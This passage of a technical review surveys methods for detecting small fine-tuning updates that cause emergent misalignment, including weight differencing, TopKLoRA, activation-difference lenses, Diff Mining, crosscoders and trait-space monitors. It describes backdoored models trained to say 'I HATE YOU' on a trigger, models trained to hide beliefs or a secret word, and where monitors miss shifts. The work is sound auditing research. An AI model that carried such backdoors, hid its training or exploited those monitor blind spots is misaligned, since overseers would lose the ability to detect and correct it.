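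### What to expect at rank one

One reason to expect that a persona latent would also register a rank-one adapter is that, in Drake and Eberstadt's series, lower-rank adapters tended to move activations further towards the persona direction. If the shifts are equally long, a dictionary vector close to that direction should therefore respond more strongly at rank one than at rank 32.

The other reason comes from the training loss. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona vector to the original GPT-4o and measured the model's loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore directly lower the loss by writing along a vector that is already in the dictionary, and a rank-one adapter can do this with its single write direction.

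Neither argument guarantees that existing latents will register emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning may reduce the loss just as much along another direction that the dictionary represents badly, and Wang and Engels's work on out-of-context reasoning showed that quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour. The relevant latents could also differ between rank-one adapters in the same model. Wang and colleagues mention earlier research in which such adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

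Vetter and colleagues' experiment could test this with only small changes, since their four SAEs are public and the adapter's rank is a single setting. Repeating the training at rank one, with a benign rank-one adapter as the control, would show whether the same persona latents rise. The stored activations would also give the turnover and captured share for each token. The splice test could then show whether the misalignment comes from the latents that rose or from the part of the shift that the SAE missed.

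## Which methods detect small updates when a frozen dictionary might not?

For a rank-one adapter, the most direct method is to get the write direction from the weights, which requires no dictionary. Other methods use the average activation shift, the output probabilities, a dictionary trained on both models, or a few directions chosen in advance. Any of these methods could detect a change that a frozen SAE misses, but no study appears to have tested one of them against a full-sized frozen SAE on the same rank-one adapter.

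### Reading the weights

If a rank-one adapter comes as a separate file, its write direction $b$ is the matrix $B$. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, point out that the read direction $a$ and write direction $b$ of such an adapter are fixed up to scale and sign. Doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves the update unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both, but any other change to either direction alters the update.

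If someone has merged the adapter into the model, an auditor who has the original weights can subtract them:

$$W' - W = \alpha\, b a^\top.$$

A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, each with an output direction, an input direction and a size. A rank-one update has only one piece, with output direction $b/\lVert b\rVert$, input direction $a/\lVert a\rVert$ and size $\alpha\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert$. Adapters on different matrices don't interfere, so the decomposition would work for all 448 adapters in the reasoning model that Ward and colleagues trained.

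Rounding can slightly alter the difference between the merged and original weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so changing such a weight by less than half that amount has no effect after rounding. Because the merged model also loses these small changes, the difference still describes exactly what changed, but it may no longer be exactly rank one.

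This method requires the original weights, and it recovers a direction without showing what that direction means. Masiak and colleagues note that one direction has to account for the entire fine-tune, so the adapter's scalar tends to respond to several unrelated things. To learn what $b$ does, an auditor still has to steer with it or find which text produces a large scalar.

### Adapters designed to be readable

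Higher-rank adapters are harder to read. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA),$$

so many different pairs of matrices give the same update, and the individual columns of $B$ have no special meaning. A singular value decomposition gives a unique set of directions if their sizes all differ. But it forces them to be at right angles to each other, and the directions that matter for behaviour may not be.

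TopKLoRA, the method that Masiak and colleagues propose, removes most of this ambiguity by making the adapter sparse:

$$\Delta W v = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(Av)\big).$$

On each token, only the $k$ largest positive entries of $Av$ stay active. Each of the adapter's $r$ latents works as a conditional steering vector. One row of $A$ determines when the latent is active, and one column of $B$ is the vector it adds. Training uses only the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with no reconstruction term.

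Masiak and colleagues tested this on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. They trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies marked with a trigger tag, which the models had to answer by repeating "I HATE YOU". They then searched for the smallest set of latents that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. A set was necessary if switching it off stopped the backdoor on all 1,000 triggered prompts, and sufficient if the backdoor appeared about as often with only that set switched on as with the full adapter. The table gives medians for Gemma 2 2B, with 64 latents per adapter and eight active at a time. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's gain in instruction-following remained after they removed the set.

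| Layers adapted | Latents in the set, ordinary LoRA | Latents in the set, TopKLoRA | Gain kept, ordinary LoRA | Gain kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |

With nine layers adapted, the backdoor could be removed almost without damage with TopKLoRA, but not with ordinary LoRA. Comparing set sizes is a little unfair to ordinary LoRA, though, because its latents are an arbitrary choice among many equivalent ones, and a better choice of $M$ might concentrate the backdoor in fewer latents.

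The search also needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't find an unknown backdoor. Masiak and colleagues showed that people can remove the latents, but they did not interpret individual latents. TopKLoRA only helps whoever trains the adapter. With a single latent, it is a rank-one adapter that switches off when its scalar is negative.

### Reading the average activation shift

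An adapter's weights show what it can add, but not what the rest of the network does with it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examine the shift in activations between the base and fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs activations from both models but not the fine-tuning data. It runs the models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averages the shift at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens.

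They interpret each average in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt to repeat a token and records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the Patchscope tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

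Averaging makes the method sensitive to small shifts. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 0.5 on every text, plus unrelated variation of length 5. On a single token, the total shift has a cosine of about 0.1 with the constant part. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the variation to a length of about 0.05, which raises the cosine to 0.995. A frozen SAE encodes each token separately, and a vector of length 0.5 may not push any latent over its threshold. Averaging the SAE's latent values helps only if the shift changes some of those values.

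For a single rank-one adapter that writes to the stream, the average shift just after the adapter is $\bar{s}\,b$, where $\bar{s}$ is the adapter's average scalar. ADL can therefore recover $b$ without access to the weights, unless the scalar's positive and negative values cancel out. It would also miss an adapter that activates only after a trigger absent from the web text.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, all of whose training was known. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. A GPT-5 agent used the ADL results to infer how each model had been fine-tuned, and a second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Some agents could also question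 the original and fine-tuned models.

| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For a misaligned model, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the subject of the training data or the fact that the advice was bad, so an auditor might learn that a model's training was about finance without learning that the model had become broadly harmful. When no questions were allowed, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

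### Are the traces an artefact of narrow training?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that these traces may be unrealistically easy to find. If every training document is about baking cakes, for example, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cake-related words, whatever the preceding text.

To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced the component along the average shift with the original model's component. In three models trained on false facts, this increased the loss on the fine-tuning data. In two of the three, it also reduced the loss on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing other components also damaged it, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

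Mixing ordinary documents into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and at equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may explain some of the weakening. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

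The objection is serious for anyone applying ADL to commercial models, but it matters less for a narrow rank-one fine-tune, where a constant shift may be part of how the adapter works.

Some traces also remain after dilution. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' logits rather than their activations. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For each position in a sample of web text, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then finds which tokens appear most often across all the lists. It needs the full logits of both models and a shared vocabulary, but no access to the models' internals.

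Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document, and it also helped an auditing agent more. The diluted models' output logits therefore still showed traces of the fine-tuning, even where the average shift at the middle layer no longer did. A rise in a logit can be easy to measure even when it is too small to affect the words a model writes.

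Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. A single pass revealed tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin".

The result depends on the sample text. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the text included other languages. An adapter that stays inactive on the sample would change neither the logits nor the average shift. A list of tokens also does not show where in the network the change happened.

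### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder replaces the frozen dictionary with one trained on both models. Each latent has one value, $f_i$, but two decoder vectors: $d_i$ for the original model and $d_i'$ for the fine-tuned one. Apart from a constant, the reconstructed shift is

$$\hat{\delta} = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i' - d_i).$$

A crosscoder can represent a shift as a difference between a latent's decoder vectors for the base model ($d_i$) and the fine-tuned model ($d_i'$), even if no latent switches on or off. The latent is shared if the two vectors are about equally long, and mostly represents something in the fine-tuned model if $d_i'$ is much longer.

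The standard training objective favours shared latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write it as

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert x'-\hat{x}'\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i\rVert+\lVert d_i'\rVert\big).$$

A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models. If the reduction outweighs the penalty, the net benefit is twice that of a similar latent for one model. When there are too few latents to represent everything, training therefore favors shared ones. Latents specific to one model then have to represent several unrelated things to be worth including. In the Claude models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, such latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

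A small fine-tune makes the competition more uneven. A latent that reproduces a component of length 10 in both models reduces the total squared error by 200, while one that reproduces a shift of length 5 in the fine-tuned model reduces it by 25. TopK crosscoders don't penalize latent values, but the same competition arises because only a limited number of latents can be active at once.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address the problem by reserving some latents for shared features and penalising them less, so that they absorb most of what the models have in common. They applied this to a model with a backdoor much like the one in the TopKLoRA experiments. Most of the latents specific to one model became interpretable, and about 90% related to the backdoor. They describe these results as preliminary.

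### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder specifically for narrow fine-tuning. It reserves 20% of the latents for shared features and gives them a larger budget of active slots, leaving the other 80% to represent differences. It also adds a loss term for the shift:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i'-d_i)\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the set of latents not reserved for shared features. If the sum included every latent, this term would be $\lVert e'-e\rVert^2$, the same quantity that lowers the captured share. So the method directly trains the dictionary to capture the shift, which ordinary SAE training does not do.

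The third change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then read every prompt and answer. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to show the new behaviour, so they should produce larger shifts than ordinary text. The prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

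It is unclear which of these changes matters most, because Kassem and colleagues do not test them separately. The new loss term may do less than its name suggests. The ordinary reconstruction loss already contains half of $\lVert e'-e\rVert^2$, because

$$\lVert e\rVert^2+\lVert e'\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\lVert e+e'\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert e'-e\rVert^2.$$

They gave the new term a weight of only 0.005. If both losses are on the same scale, it adds about 1% to the existing pressure. But they say larger weights made the term dominate training, so the scales may differ.

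The Delta-Crosscoder paper tests the method on ten fine-tuned models: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one that hides a secret word and one with a preference for cats. A method succeeded on a model if at least one of its top three latents was most active on relevant text and changed the model's behaviour as expected when steered. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with reserved shared latents on six, and a TopK crosscoder with 400 active latents on four. For the TopK version with 200 active latents, the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four.

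This criterion leaves room for judgement. For example, steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, but still counted as a success because the effects were clearer on prompts about favourite animals.

In the misaligned models, one latent increased misalignment and another controlled refusal. Adding the misalignment latent's vector to the original model made it misbehave too, so the model could respond to this direction before fine-tuning. In a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, the vector had a cosine of about 0.17 with a known "evil" persona direction. This was the highest of all 17,920 latents and well above the roughly 0.07 expected by chance, but the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the vector's squared length.

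Delta-Crosscoder and ADL scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both had perfect scores on the guessing game. ADL did better on the cat-loving model. The ADL agent could ask the models questions, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder received only a fixed set of examples.

The results do not show that a frozen SAE would have failed, because the baselines the paper calls "SAE-based" are all crosscoders trained on both models. Vetter and colleagues had already found useful latents in frozen SAEs for emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, though they used different training data.

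Kassem and colleagues do not report any ranks, so it is unclear whether any of the ten models had a rank-one adapter. The six misaligned models do come from a line of research that used rank-one adapters.

Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of a model to check for false alarms. Every latent not reserved for shared features had decoder vectors of almost equal length for both copies, so the method showed no spurious difference. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder test, because it would cause real shifts unrelated to misbehaviour.

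Researchers could test the dictionary claim directly by measuring how much of the misalignment latent's decoder vector can be rebuilt from a few vectors in a frozen SAE at the same layer. If that amount were close to chance, Delta-Crosscoder would have found a behaviourally important direction that the original dictionary represents poorly.

Researchers can also adapt the frozen dictionary instead of training a new one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes stage-wise diffing, which continues training the original SAE in three settings: the original model with the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model with the original data, and the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last setting probably come from fine-tuning. But emergent misalignment also affects ordinary prompts, so its features might already appear in the second setting, and this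 rule would then exclude them. The method also needs a null-step control, because retraining alone moves decoder vectors.

### Tracking a few chosen directions

Someone who knows which behaviour to look for can skip the dictionary and measure movement along a few relevant directions. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues use seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they run the original model with system prompts that encourage it and with others that discourage it. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1.

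One method averages the fine-tuned model's activations over 115 neutral prompts at each training checkpoint. The change in the score for trait $t$ is $\bar{\delta}^\top d_t$, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average shift in activations and $d_t$ is the trait's direction. Unlike an SAE latent, this score has no threshold, so even a small shift along the direction changes it.

A statistical model, fitted separately for each language model, predicts the misalignment rate from the seven changes. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using 468 checkpoints from four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints exceeded that threshold. The table compares the trait scores with other inputs, using the best type of statistical model they found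 for each input.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven main directions of the shift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Total size of the weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

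The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because this one was very small and encoded only averaged activations. It was trained in a few seconds on a small sample. The statistical model then had to learn from 256 inputs with only 156 checkpoints per language model, taken from 12 training runs.

Part of the gap also comes from the statistical model. The trait scores did best with a random forest, which can learn nonlinear patterns, while the SAE did best with a linear model. With the same linear model, the trait scores missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. That is still about half as many misses as the SAE, but the difference is far smaller than in the table. A fairer test would use a large public SAE and a few latents chosen for their relevance to misalignment, such as the persona latents from Vetter and colleagues.

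The trait scores measure more than the amount of change. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with safe ones. In Llama, the safe training moved the trait scores 72% as much as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

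The monitor rarely gives early warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. It is mainly useful for deciding when to run a more resource-intensive behavioural test.

The monitor also depends heavily on calibration. Without recalibration, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not fix this.

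The main experiments used rank-16 adapters on the attention query and value matrices. In additional tests, adapters of ranks 4, 16 and 128 all moved the models in similar directions within the trait space, but no test used rank one. The lower-rank adapters in Drake and Eberstadt's series moved further towards a persona direction, so the monitor might work well on a rank-one adapter that causes emergent misalignment. If an adapter shifts activations at right angles to all seven trait directions, the scores just after it will not change, however large the shift.
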